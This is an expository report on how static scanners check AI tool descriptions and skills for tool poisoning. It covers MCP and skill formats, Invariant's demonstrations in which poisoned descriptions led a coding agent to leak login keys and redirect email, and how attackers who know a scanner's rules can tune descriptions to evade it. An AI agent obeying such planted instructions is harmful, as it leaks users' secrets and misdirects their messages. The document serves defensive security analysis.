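# What static scanning of AI tool descriptions can and cannot show when attackers know the scanner's rules

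## Tool descriptions, the scanners that read them, and an attacker who knows the rules

An AI agent is a program that gives a language model a task and a set of tools, such as a web search, a calendar or a command line, and lets the model choose which tool to use and when. The model usually does not see a tool's code. It relies on a short description in ordinary language, written by the tool's publisher, and a dishonest publisher can use that description to give the model orders. Static scanners are programs that inspect these descriptions, and sometimes the files behind them, without running the tool, and report whether they look malicious. The reliability of such a report depends partly on the scanner and partly on what the publisher knew about the scanner when writing the description.

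### How a description reaches the model

Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets an AI application find and call a server's tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024. In July 2026 the MCP project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that there were more than 16,000 public servers by August 2025, that community developers had written most of them, and that the sites hosting them had no robust auditing.

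The application sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its manifest, the full list of its tool definitions. According to the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts and can describe each one. A display title, icons, an output schema and some behavioural labels are optional. The application puts the definitions and the user's request into the model's context, the text the model works from. When the model picks a tool, the application sends a `tools/call` request with the arguments and adds the result to the context.

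The specification allows a server to change its manifest over time and to return different manifests to callers with different credentials. A scanner therefore sees only the manifest that the server returns for the scanner's credentials at the time of the request.

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) audited the code of twelve frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents. A tool description is free text with no limit on length or content, and the frameworks insert it into the model's context word for word. The audit found no intentional defence against poisoned descriptions in any of the twelve frameworks. Once the text is in the context, the model cannot reliably tell a publisher's description from a user's command. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in April 2025 that language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding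 tokens", tokens being the fragments of words that a model processes.

*Jumping the line* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, gave the name "line jumping" to attacks that take effect before the agent has called any tool. A dialog that asks the user to approve each call appears too late to keep the description out of the agent's context. Ordinary programming interfaces rarely have this problem, because they are mostly static and a machine can validate them. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) argue in *MCP-DPT* that MCP, by contrast, puts natural-language text in the control loop.

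Honest tool descriptions also influence the model, and would be useless if they didn't, so a scanner cannot treat influence as the sign of an attack. For example, the MCP specification advises a server that keeps a shopping basket for the user to state in the tool's description how long the basket lasts, so that the model can take this into account.

A skill is a folder of written instructions, and often scripts, that an agent loads to gain an ability. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires one file of instructions and allows any number of others, which the agent loads in stages. At startup, it loads only the name and description of each skill, about 100 tokens. It loads the main instructions, ideally under 5,000 tokens, when it decides that the skill fits the task, and opens the other files as needed. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes the amount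 of material a skill can hold as effectively unbounded, and notes that an agent can run a bundled script without reading it into its context.

A tool definition describes what a server will do, while a skill is a set of instructions for the agent to follow, so a rule that fires on "instructions to the model" would fire on every skill. The scanner also has far more to read in a skill, but it can inspect the skill's scripts because they are in the folder, whereas the code of a remote MCP server normally stays with its publisher. Anthropic advises installing skills from trusted sources and auditing the files of any others.

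### Tool poisoning

Invariant Labs, a company that researched AI agent security, disclosed tool poisoning on 1 April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) defined the attack as embedding malicious instructions in MCP tool descriptions, where they are visible to the model but not to the user. More generally, tool poisoning means placing instructions aimed at the model, against the user's interest, in any part of a tool definition.

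In a mild hypothetical case, a tool converts cups of flour into grams. Its description explains the units, then includes a request that the assistant recommend one brand of kitchen scale in every answer without giving the reason. The conversion is always correct. The user sees the tool's name, a number of grams and what looks like friendly advice.

Invariant demonstrated attacks with more serious consequences. In one, the description of an arithmetic tool led Cursor, a coding agent, to read the user's private login keys and pass them to the tool as an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog hid the argument that held the keys. In another, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and to a malicious server. The description of a tool on the malicious server contained a false rule about the email tool, and Cursor then sent every message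 to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack worked even if Cursor never called the malicious tool. Inspecting only what that tool's code does would have revealed nothing wrong.

Demonstrations on one agent show that an attack is possible, but not how often it works. Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios against 18 models through the twelve frameworks, using tools that actually executed, and found an overall success rate of 22.9 percent. In about 65 percent of the successful cases, the evidence showed only that the agent had dispatched a call to the attacker's tool, while in 12 percent the researchers confirmed the theft of a secret. The success rate depended mostly on the model. It was 0.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 49.7 percent for Amazon's Nova Pro, whereas nine of the frameworks fell between 23 and 26 percent. The danger from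 a poisoned description that gets past a scanner therefore depends largely on which model the agent uses.

### What scanners take in and what they return

The simplest kind of scanner applies pattern rules, which are fixed tests that fire when certain text is present. A rule is often a regular expression, a formula that matches a family of strings. For the kitchen-scale case, a rule might fire whenever "assistant" appears within ten words of "recommend". The scanner returns the name of any rule that fired, usually with a severity. It always gives the same result for the same text and uses very little compute, and a person can see exactly why a rule fired. But it misses wording that the rule's author did not foresee.

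A language-model judge reads the same text along with a prompt that defines what counts as malicious, and returns a verdict, often with a category and an explanation. It can recognise a paraphrase that no rule covers. But its answers may vary between runs, and Willison's complaint applies to it too, because it is also a language model with an attacker's text in its context.

Hash comparison, by contrast, checks whether a definition has changed since the user approved it, not whether the approved text was harmful. A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find a second text that produces the same string. The scanner stores the definition's hash when the user approves it, then later computes the hash again and checks that the two match. Refusing or reporting any definition that no longer matches its stored hash is called pinning. Invariant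 recommended it in the April 2025 disclosure as a defense against publishers who alter a tool after approval.

Two products combine these methods. Cisco's open-source *MCP Scanner* has three engines that a user can run together or separately. The first applies rules written in YARA, a pattern language that malware analysts use, and users can add their own. The second is a language-model judge, and the third sends the material to AI Defense, Cisco's commercial service. The scanner accepts a live server or a saved manifest, and a separate mode analyses a server's source code. It can list findings by severity, and its programming interface also marks each tool as safe or not safe. In its launch post, Cisco promised analysis of how tools are "described, invoked and composed", which goes well beyond matching text.

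Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced the other product, a scanner, ten days after the disclosure. The *MCP-Scan* documentation listed both a search for poisoned descriptions and hash pinning. Snyk (2025), a software-security company, announced that it had acquired Invariant on 24 June 2025, and the program is now called Snyk Agent Scan. According to Snyk, it scans skills as well as MCP tools, runs some checks on the user's machine, and sends names and descriptions to Snyk's servers for the remaining checks.

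Snyk's scan is only partly static. According to its documentation, the scanner must start a server that runs on the user's own machine to obtain its manifest, which means executing whatever command the configuration file contains. The publisher's code therefore runs even though the scanner never calls the tools. Snyk asks for the user's consent first and recommends an isolated environment for servers the user does not trust.

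### Counting a scanner's errors

Suppose that a registry, a public catalogue of tools, holds 1,000 tools, of which 20 are malicious. A scanner goes through all of them with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious items that the scanner flags (16 of 20, or 80 percent). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags (49 of 980, or 5 percent). Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious (16 of 65, or about 25 percent). The base rate is the share of all items that are malicious (2 percent).

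Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, precision depends on the base rate. If 500 of the 1,000 tools were malicious, the same recall and false-positive rate would produce 400 correct flags and 25 wrong ones, a precision of 94 percent. Shaikh and Montaruli report that a regular-expression scanner rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and 7.2 percent of 125 harmless descriptions. A reader can calculate a recall of 44 percent from these figures, but can't calculate the scanner's precision in a real registry without knowing the base rate there.

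In the table, a tool picked at random before the scan had a 2 percent chance of being malicious. Of the 935 tools that passed, 4 were malicious, so the chance fell to 0.4 percent, about a fifth of what it was. This reduction assumes that the 20 malicious publishers wrote their descriptions without regard to the scanner.

### An attacker who has a copy of the scanner

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who publishes a malicious server and controls all its code and public documentation, while the users, the application and the model are honest. Shaikh and Montaruli assume an attacker who can write the tool's descriptions, schemas and results, but cannot change the user's messages, the framework's source code or the model.

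The informed attacker also has the advantage of knowing the scanner, and can read its rules, test drafts on a private copy, and publish only what passes. Anyone can do this with Cisco's pattern rules by downloading the scanner and running it on a saved file. The defender never sees the drafts that failed. Snyk's remote analysis is harder to study in private because a user needs an account, the text goes to Snyk, and Snyk blocks accounts that use the standard service for large-scale scanning. An attacker therefore gets fewer trials and leaves a record of them, but may not need many to improve a single description.

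If all 20 malicious publishers in the table work this way and succeed, the scanner flags none of them but still flags 49 harmless tools. Of the 951 tools that pass, 20 are malicious, or 2.1 percent, so a clean result leaves the user no better informed than before the scan. The measured recall of 80 percent was correct for the descriptions in the sample, which an informed attacker does not publish.

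An attacker who can try several drafts needs less luck to get one past the scanner than a recall of 80 percent suggests. If each draft independently had an 80 percent chance of being flagged, the chance that ten drafts would all be flagged is 0.8 to the tenth power, about 11 percent. Assuming independence probably overstates the attacker's chances, because drafts by one author resemble each other. But the calculation also leaves out what the attacker learns from seeing which rule fired, which would improve those chances.

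The attacker's revised text must still influence the agent as well as avoid every rule, so a good set of rules might push attackers towards wordings too weak to work. Testing whether rules do this requires measuring, on the same text, both whether the scanner passes it and whether the agent acts on it.

Every publisher can rewrite its own tool description, but changing the scanner's rules is a separate power. "Rules" here includes the patterns, the judge's prompt, any list of exceptions, and the stored hashes of approved definitions. To change these, an attacker needs access to the user's files or the scanner's code, or influence over the person who approves changes. The two powers need separate defenses, as hash comparison shows. If a publisher rewrites a description after approval, its hash no longer matches the stored one, and the scanner can detect the change. An attacker who can replace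 the stored hash defeats this check without any cryptographic skill, and better patterns wouldn't stop them. Strictly limiting who can edit the files would help, but it wouldn't stop a publisher from rewriting a description.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defence should hold even when the attacker knows its design. Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed this for military ciphers in 1883, and cryptographers have long accepted it. A good cipher meets this standard because its security rests on a key, which the user can quickly replace. Pattern rules have no key, so anyone who reads them knows everything that determines the verdict. A language-model judge's verdicts are harder to predict from its prompt, but an attacker with a copy of the judge can test descriptions on it. Hash comparison meets the standard because knowing the function and the stored hash does not help anyone write a different description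 that matches.

Under this principle, a scanner's figures should come from tests in which the attacker has the rules, because some attacker eventually will. The principle still allows secrecy. Keeping the rules secret can slow an attacker down, though publishing them lets users find mistakes in them.

### Text, capability and intent

A scanner's output can contain three kinds of claim. The first is a claim about the text of a description, such as "The kitchen-scale tool's description contains a request that the assistant recommend a brand." Anyone with the description can check this claim.

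"This tool can send the user's recipes to another company" is a claim about capability, and its truth depends on the code, the permissions and the network, so the description cannot settle it. MCP lets publishers label their tools, for example as read-only, but the project's maintainers explained in March 2026 that such a label is a hint and not a guarantee, because an untrusted server can declare a tool read-only and delete files anyway (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anyone who needs certainty that a tool cannot leak data should use network controls or an isolated environment. The maintainers add that risk depends on the combination of tools. For example, a search through the user's email becomes more dangerous when the same agent can also send data out.

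"The publisher wants to profit at the user's expense" is a claim about intent. Suppose the manufacturer of the scale wrote the same description for the assistant in its own online shop, where customers expect to hear about its products. The purpose would be legitimate, but a scanner that has only the text must return the same verdict in both cases.

The same scanner can have a different error count depending on what it claims about a tool. Suppose that all 65 flagged tools in the table contain a sentence addressed to the assistant. The scanner's precision is 100 percent if it reports only that such a sentence is present, but 25 percent if it reports the tools as malicious. A single "safe" value, such as the one in Cisco's programming interface, treats the absence of a pattern as evidence for the wider claim that the tool isn't malicious. If an attacker who knows the rules rewrites a description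 to pass, it is still true that the pattern is absent, but a user who relies on "safe" is now wrong about the tool.

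## Cohen's proof about virus detection and what it says about judging intent

To report "safe" correctly for every tool, a scanner would have to predict what software will do by reading it. Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can examine every other program and correctly identify the viruses. The proof is about what programs do, not what their programmers intend. Intent makes judging tool descriptions harder still, because an honest publisher and a dishonest one can use the same words.

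### A program that does the opposite of what its detector predicts

Cohen defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. The definition does not mention harm. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, described a useful virus that would ask the user's permission and then compress programs to save disk space. A compiler, the software that turns source code into a runnable program, also counts as a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. Because the definition does not depend on intent, whether a program is a virus has a definite answer.

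The proof assumes that a perfect detector exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that a detector, D, can read the text of any program, always finishes, and always reports correctly whether the program is a virus.
2. D is itself a program, so a programmer can include it in another program, C, and have C run D on C's own text.
3. The programmer writes C so that it infects another program if D reports "not a virus", and infects nothing if D reports "virus".
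4. If D reports "virus", C infects nothing and so is not a virus. If D reports "not a virus", C infects another program and so is one. D is wrong either way, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right.

Improving D does not help, because the programmer can build a new C around the improved version. C resembles an attacker with a private copy of the scanner, except that C runs its copy after release. Cohen also noted that a simple scanner could recognise one particular virus by a marker in the files it infects, but a human attacker who knew about the check could easily change the marker. Similarly, an attacker who knows how much suspicious activity triggers an alarm can keep the virus below that threshold. Cohen suggested an adaptive threshold that attackers could not easily work out.

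Cohen's proof shows that every detector gets at least one program wrong, but a different detector may get that program right. In 2000, Chess and White proved that a single virus, able to take many forms, can exist that no detector identifies without error, even if the detector's author has a copy of it. Juan Tapiador explains their result in the 3OHA blog post *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024).

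### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice had proved a much more general result in 1951. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable. Whether a program ever sends data to another computer is undecidable, although it is easy to check whether the program's text contains the word "send". The theorem therefore limits a scanner report's claims about capability but not its claims about text, which are the only claims a pattern rule can directly support.

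David Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017), shows why the result extends beyond viruses. The argument starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can answer this for every program. Evans takes any program, P, and redirects its changes to temporary copies of files, so that P itself cannot infect anything. Evans then adds an instruction that infects a real file once P has finished. The combined program is a virus if P finishes and harmless if P runs forever. A perfect virus detector would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such detector can exist. The same argument works if the added instruction deletes a photograph or sends an email, provided that P cannot do the same thing earlier.

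### What a detector can still do

These proofs rule out a detector that always finishes and is right about every possible program. They give no error rate for the programs people write, and Evans notes that a detector could be right nearly all the time. A measured recall of 80 percent or 99.9 percent is consistent with Cohen's proof.

A detector will never approve a virus if it approves only programs that it can prove harmless. But it will also reject many harmless programs because it cannot analyse them. Cohen warned that such cautious policies make a system less and less usable for sharing, until its users are almost isolated from one another.

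The proofs also assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a detector could in principle simulate a program until it either finished or repeated a state. Evans gives the example of a machine with 16 kilobytes of memory, which has 2 to the power 131,072 possible states. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so this method has no practical value.

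Restricting the language is more useful. Cohen pointed out that a system that only displays files cannot spread a virus, whatever the files contain. Such a system might be enough for reading mail, but not for developing software. Evans adds that a defender can modify a suspicious program instead of judging it, for example by redirecting its changes to temporary files. This is one way to limit what a tool may do.

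In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) showed in practice that attackers could evade even advanced scanners that analysed what code does instead of matching known byte sequences. They concluded that static analysis alone might no longer be sufficient, and that dynamic analysis, which observes a program while it runs, is a necessary complement. Even with dynamic analysis, someone must still define which uses of system services are legitimate, because, as Cohen had pointed out, a virus uses the same services as legitimate programs.

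All of this applies directly to the code behind a tool and to the scripts in a skill. It applies less directly to a description, which is finite text that the publisher does not run as a program. A tester can give the description to a particular model and see what the agent does. But if the agent emails a file to some address, the tester still has to find out whether the user would have wanted that.

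### Identical descriptions with different facts behind them

Suppose a bakery installs a tool for writing invoices. The tool's description tells the agent to email each invoice to the customer and send a copy to an address at Northfield Records, an invented company.

In the first case, Northfield is an archive that the bakery pays to keep its accounts. The owner has signed a contract and expects the copies, and the accounts would be incomplete without them. In the second case, Northfield belongs to the tool's publisher, who collects and sells the names and addresses of the bakery's customers. The owner has never heard of Northfield. The description is identical in both cases, and the code may be too.

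As with the kitchen scale, a scanner that has only the description cannot tell the two cases apart, and a larger model or more computing time would not help. The answer depends on who owns Northfield and what the baker has agreed to, which the description does not determine. In Cohen's proof, by contrast, the program's text determines what the program will do, and the difficulty is working that out.

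Either fact can matter by itself. Suppose Northfield is an honest archive, and a florist installs the same tool without knowing about the copies. Details about the florist's customers then go to a company the florist never chose, although nobody involved is a thief. Evans gives a similar example of a program that replaces advertisements in web pages. It may be malware, an ad blocker the computer's owner wanted, or a trade-off the owner knowingly accepted.

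Researchers have tried to narrow this gap by comparing what a skill does with what its stated purpose requires. *SKILLLITE* (2026) describes a system in which a small language model lists the abilities a skill's declared task would reasonably need. For example, a skill that deploys software may need network access, while one that processes documents may not. The system examines unexpected behaviour further without assuming it is malicious. This comparison would expose an invoice tool that asked for the user's login keys, but it cannot separate the two bakery cases, because an invoice tool might well send copies to an archive.

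*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) includes judging rules that handle this uncertainty by demanding evidence. A skill that transfers data because its task requires it doesn't count as stealing the data. To reject a skill, a judge must find unauthorised access or disclosure in the supplied material and identify the recipient or the purpose; hypothetical misuse isn't enough. These rules protect legitimate skills that look malicious, but a judge who followed them would probably accept the invoice tool even in the case where the publisher sells the customers' details.

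Some datasets have a separate label for unresolved cases. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) sorted 182,699 source records by the claim about intent that each source supported, and labelled 8,779 as malicious and 29,840 as uncertain. The uncertain records include ambiguous scanner alerts that further investigation might resolve, so their number does not measure how often text leaves intent open. But counting them all as malicious, or all as benign, would greatly change a scanner's measured precision and recall.

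### Impossibility arguments for language filters

Since 2023, researchers have published impossibility results for filters that read a language model's inputs or outputs. Whether these results apply to tool descriptions depends on their assumptions.

#### Censoring text by its meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied filters meant to block forbidden meanings, however they are worded. Their first argument applies Rice's theorem to text that contains programs. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited inputs and memory.

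Their second argument applies to text of limited length. They assume that a model can put its answer into any reversible code a user specifies, that the user may know how to decode the result, and that a filter must forbid a coded version of a forbidden text if the recipient can decode it. For any permitted text, some reversible code turns a forbidden text into exactly that permitted one, and the filter cannot determine whether the user has the code. A consistent filter must therefore forbid everything or permit everything.

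These assumptions fit a user trying to extract forbidden information from a model, but not a publisher who writes a short tool description for strangers' agents. The publisher and the agent share no private code. If the description explained a code, the scanner could read the explanation. If the agent's model already knew the code from its training, a judge based on a similar model might know it too. A registry could also refuse any description that is not in plain language. Glukhov and colleagues limit this result to a model's outputs, whereas a tool description is an input.

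Glukhov and colleagues make another argument that applies better here. Pieces of text that are each acceptable can be harmful when combined, and a filter that sees one piece at a time cannot detect this. An agent may have definitions from several servers in its context at once, so a scanner that checks each server separately has the same weakness. A scanner that read everything in the agent's context would have more of the necessary information. They caution that the attack can require strong assumptions about what the attacker knows.

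They also describe a way around this problem, which is to permit only templates that someone has approved in advance. For example, a registry might allow "Converts [quantity] from [unit] to [unit]" and reject any description that fits no template. The publisher of the kitchen-scale tool described earlier could then no longer use its description to ask the assistant to recommend a brand. Reviewers could check every template, but publishers would lose the freedom to explain unusual tools. The scanner also still could not determine from a template such as "Sends [document] to [address]" who owned the address.

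#### Filters with less computing power than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used cryptography to show that no fast filter can protect some models. Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take at least a set amount of computing time to solve. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a specially built model, and a source of harmful prompts for it, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The model has enough time to solve a puzzle hidden in the prompt and recover a harmful request, but the filter does not.

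Two other theorems cover slower filters, including any that run in polynomial time (roughly, any that are practical for large inputs). In one, the attacker and the model share a secret key, and in the other, the attacker uses the model's public key. A fourth theorem covers filters on a model's output, including some with more computing power than the model. Its proof constructs a model and a standard of harm for which the filter fails.

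The cryptographic assumptions are reasonable, but the other assumptions fit tool descriptions poorly. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main theorem may behave in a contrived way. They prove only that such a model exists, which doesn't show that the models people use behave like it. A malicious publisher normally controls the description but not the agent's model, and an ordinary model would not look for the concealed puzzle.

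The difference in speed depends on the scanner. Pattern rules use far less computation than the agent's model, but a language-model judge doesn't have to. It may read a description only once, before installation, so it can take several minutes and even use the same model as the agent.

A short description also leaves little room for a puzzle. The puzzle in the main proof uses a large number that is the product of two primes. If that number has 2,048 bits, a common size in cryptography, and each word choice can hide five bits, a figure invented for illustration, the number alone would need about 410 words. To get this protection, a registry would have to limit the length of descriptions.

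Ball and colleagues argue that contrived results still deserve attention. They cite the theft of more than $60 million in 2016 from programs on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, through a type of flaw that had once seemed theoretical. Their argument is a good reason not to promise that a filter using little compute can protect every possible model, but it does not prove that a particular scanner will miss a particular poisoned description.

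#### Two situations that look the same

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes the argument closest to the bakery example. It extends contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, to an agent's actions. Under this theory, whether a transfer of information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions of the transfer, such as consent.

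Their theorem concerns two situations in which an agent has exactly the same information, including the results of any checks it has made. An action is appropriate in the first situation, while in the second an attacker has created the same appearance and the action is inappropriate. The agent cannot tell the situations apart, so it acts with the same probability *p* in both. It wrongly refuses with probability 1 − *p* in the first and wrongly acts with probability *p* in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50 percent or more.

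The same calculation applies to a scanner that either passes or flags a description. If it passes the invoice description 90 percent of the time, it misses the malicious version 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags the honest one 10 percent of the time. Changing the rules can reduce one error only by increasing the other.

The share of publishers who are dishonest partly determines which error matters more. Suppose 100 publishers submit the invoice description and 5 of them are dishonest. Passing every copy produces 5 errors, and flagging every copy produces 95. A registry might reasonably pass them all, but it would then admit all 5 dishonest publishers.

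The theorem's main assumption is that the two situations look identical. This holds for the bakery if the scanner has only the description, but may not if the scanner can check other facts. A reliable record of who owns Northfield would distinguish the first two cases, but the scanner would still have to ask the florist about consent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that their theorem does not prove that indistinguishable situations exist in every deployment, so the result is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

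Many malicious descriptions have no plausible honest equivalent. For example, the description of Invariant's arithmetic tool told the agent to read the user's private login keys, and a scanner can flag that request with little risk of rejecting an honest calculator. Cohen's theorem gives no estimate of how many attacks could pass as legitimate requests, but an attacker who knows the scanner's rules has a reason to look for them. Those attacks are limited to harms that can result from a request an honest tool might also make.

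Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested existing filters on 4,200 pairs of emails that were identical except for one clause. In one email, the clause claimed that the recipient's AI assistant already had authority to act, while in the other it made a neutral request or invitation. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier for malicious instructions, had to distinguish them using only the emails. The probability that a classifier would score a randomly chosen email with the claim higher than one without it was 0.43 for one version and 0.59 for the other, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

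This experiment does not demonstrate the theorem, because the paired emails were not identical. A classifier trained to detect claims of authority might separate them easily. But it still could not distinguish true claims from false ones, and if it flagged them all, it would block genuine approvals.

Facts from outside a message can help. In another experiment, the researchers gave agents a limited task and then a request that went beyond it. Without a record of earlier legitimate requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9 percent of the excessive requests and GPT-5.4 carried out 36.2 percent. With that record, the figures fell to 7.0 and 24.5 percent. A scanner that checks a description before publication has no such record for the people who will later install the tool, so it must give the baker and the florist the same verdict.

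## Spam filtering as a game between the filter and the sender

Research on spam offers a way to calculate how much effort an attacker needs to evade a filter, which the impossibility proofs do not measure. By the early 2000s, spammers were disguising their messages and inventing new disguises as filter makers adjusted to the old ones. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described this contest as a game in which the filter and the sender each try to get the highest payoff.

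### Payoffs and the cheapest disguise

A feature is anything the filter can measure in a message, such as whether a certain word is present. The filter reads the features and either flags the message or passes it. Before sending spam, the sender can change some of its features, but each change has a cost, including lost sales. A message that no longer mentions the product may get through but sells nothing. In this model, honest senders do not change their messages.

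The two sides' average payoffs are:

Filter: Σ P(x, y) × [F(C(A(x)), y) − V(x)]

Sender: Σ P(x, y) × [S(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

Here x is a message as first written, and y is its true class, spam or honest. P(x, y) is the probability of that combination, and Σ sums over all combinations. A(x) is the message after the sender's changes, and C is the filter's verdict on it. F and S are the values of that verdict to the filter and the sender. V is the filter's cost of measuring the features, which is close to zero for email, and W is the cost of the sender's changes.

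Dalvi and colleagues studied naive Bayes filters, a common type that gives each feature a score and adds up the scores. A feature's score is the logarithm of its frequency in spam divided by its frequency in honest mail, so a feature that is equally common in both scores zero. The filter flags a message when

P(spam | x) / P(honest | x) > [F(pass, honest) − F(flag, honest)] / [F(flag, spam) − F(pass, spam)]

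The left side is the odds that the message is spam. The right side compares the harm of flagging an honest message with the harm of passing spam. In the experiments, a correct verdict scored 1 and passing spam scored −1. If flagging an honest message scores −10, the right side is 11 divided by 2, so the filter flags a message only if its odds of being spam are above 5.5 to 1. If flagging one scores −1,000, the odds must exceed 500.5 to 1.

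The sender looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total score below the flagging threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the gain from getting through, S(pass, spam) − S(flag, spam). Finding this set exactly can be very slow when there are many features, but Dalvi and colleagues' approximate method took half a second or less per email on average.

### A small example

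Suppose a spammer's advertisement for watches has three features that the filter scores: a subject line in capitals (4 points), the word "free" (3 points) and a link to a shop (2 points). The filter flags any message scoring 5 or more, so it flags this one, which scores 9. The sender gains 4 units of value if the message gets through, but loses 1 by removing the capitals, 2 by removing "free" and 5 by removing the link, because few readers will buy a watch without it.

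Removing any one feature leaves at least 5 points, which is still too many. Removing the capitals and "free" leaves 2 points and costs 3. Every other combination that works requires removing the link and costs at least 6. The sender therefore removes the capitals and "free", for a net gain of 1.

The filter could respond by lowering its threshold to 2. A threshold of 3 would not stop the disguised message, which scores 2. With the threshold at 2, the sender would have to remove all three features at a cost of 8, which is not worth it. But the filter would also flag every honest message with any one of the features, including a friend's note that links to a watch shop.

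Dalvi and colleagues' filter responds differently. It works out which spam messages a sender would have changed into the message it has received, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ after changes | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x for which A(x) = x′

In the example, the filter would have to allow for disguised watch advertisements among the messages that contain only the link. Suppose 60 such advertisements arrive along with 10 honest messages that have the same single feature, so the odds of spam are 6 to 1. The filter flags all 70 if flagging an honest message is worth −10, and passes all 70 if it is worth −100. As with the two bakeries, these features cannot separate the two groups, so the filter can only make the less harmful error.

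This response can also let through honest mail that the filter would otherwise block. A sender who follows the best strategy never sends the advertisement with all three features, so the filter treats a message that has all three as honest. However, a careless spammer who sends the advertisement undisguised would then get through.

### What happened with real email

Dalvi and colleagues tested three ways of changing spam, using two collections of email. One collection, Ling-Spam, held 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The sender gained 20 points for each spam message that got through. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each filter missed when it lost 10 points for flagging a legitimate message.

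| Sender's changes | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not tested |
| Adding words, at a cost per word | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, at a cost per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter caught 80 percent of the unchanged spam but no spam once the sender could add words. It flagged two legitimate messages in every test. The filter designed to account for the sender's changes flagged one legitimate message in the synonym test and none in the other two.

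The ordinary filter's collapse is good evidence of what an informed sender can do. The improved filter's recovery is weaker evidence because it depends on the order of moves and on what each side knows. That filter knew the sender's costs, payoffs and strategy, while the sender assumed that the filter had not adapted.

Dalvi and colleagues also let both sides keep adapting, with the sender making a simple approximation of the latest filter in each round. In the version where the sender added words, the filter's average utility kept alternating between two values. Words that helped the sender in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the sender stopped using them. The filter then stopped treating them as suspicious, and they became useful again. Similarly, if a scanner's maintainers delete an old rule because it no longer fires, the text it caught could become useful to attackers again.

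For a poisoned tool description, W is mostly lost influence over the agent. In the kitchen-scale case, the brand name is like the link to the watch shop, since a description that does not name the brand cannot promote it. But a spam filter can learn from thousands of disguised messages, while a scanner may see each poisoned description only once, so its maintainers would have to guess the publisher's W from much less evidence.

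### Learning a filter by testing it

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the sender knew the filter's scores. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this assumption unrealistic and studied how much a sender could learn by experiment. Their sender starts with one message that the filter flags and one that it passes, then sends test messages to an account behind the filter to see which ones arrive. The sender only needs to find a message that passes with few changes from the intended spam, which doesn't require reconstructing the whole filter.

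Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can get a message past a linear filter, such as naive Bayes, with close to the smallest change needed, using a practical number of tests. If the attacker can adjust the features smoothly, the attacker can get as close as desired to the smallest change. If each feature is either present or absent and all changes count equally, the attacker can always find a message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. This is true even though finding out whether a particular feature ever affects the verdict can be computationally intractable.

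Some filters are much harder for an attacker to learn. If a filter passes only two messages and the attacker starts with the one that suits their purpose less, they can find the other only by guessing or by trying an enormous number of possibilities. Such a filter would be useless for ordinary mail, but a registry that accepted only a few approved templates would be similarly restrictive.

Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. Against the naive Bayes filter, an attacker with a list of 23,000 English words typically needed 261,000 tests and 23 word changes. With a list of 1,000 common words, the typical attack took 25,000 tests but 34 changes. In both cases, the median number of changes was within 14 percent of the minimum, and the worst was 50 percent above it. These figures exclude the 16.3 percent of naive Bayes runs in which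 the attacker never found a feature that changed the verdict. Lowd and Meek added that an attacker with knowledge of the field could need far fewer tests.

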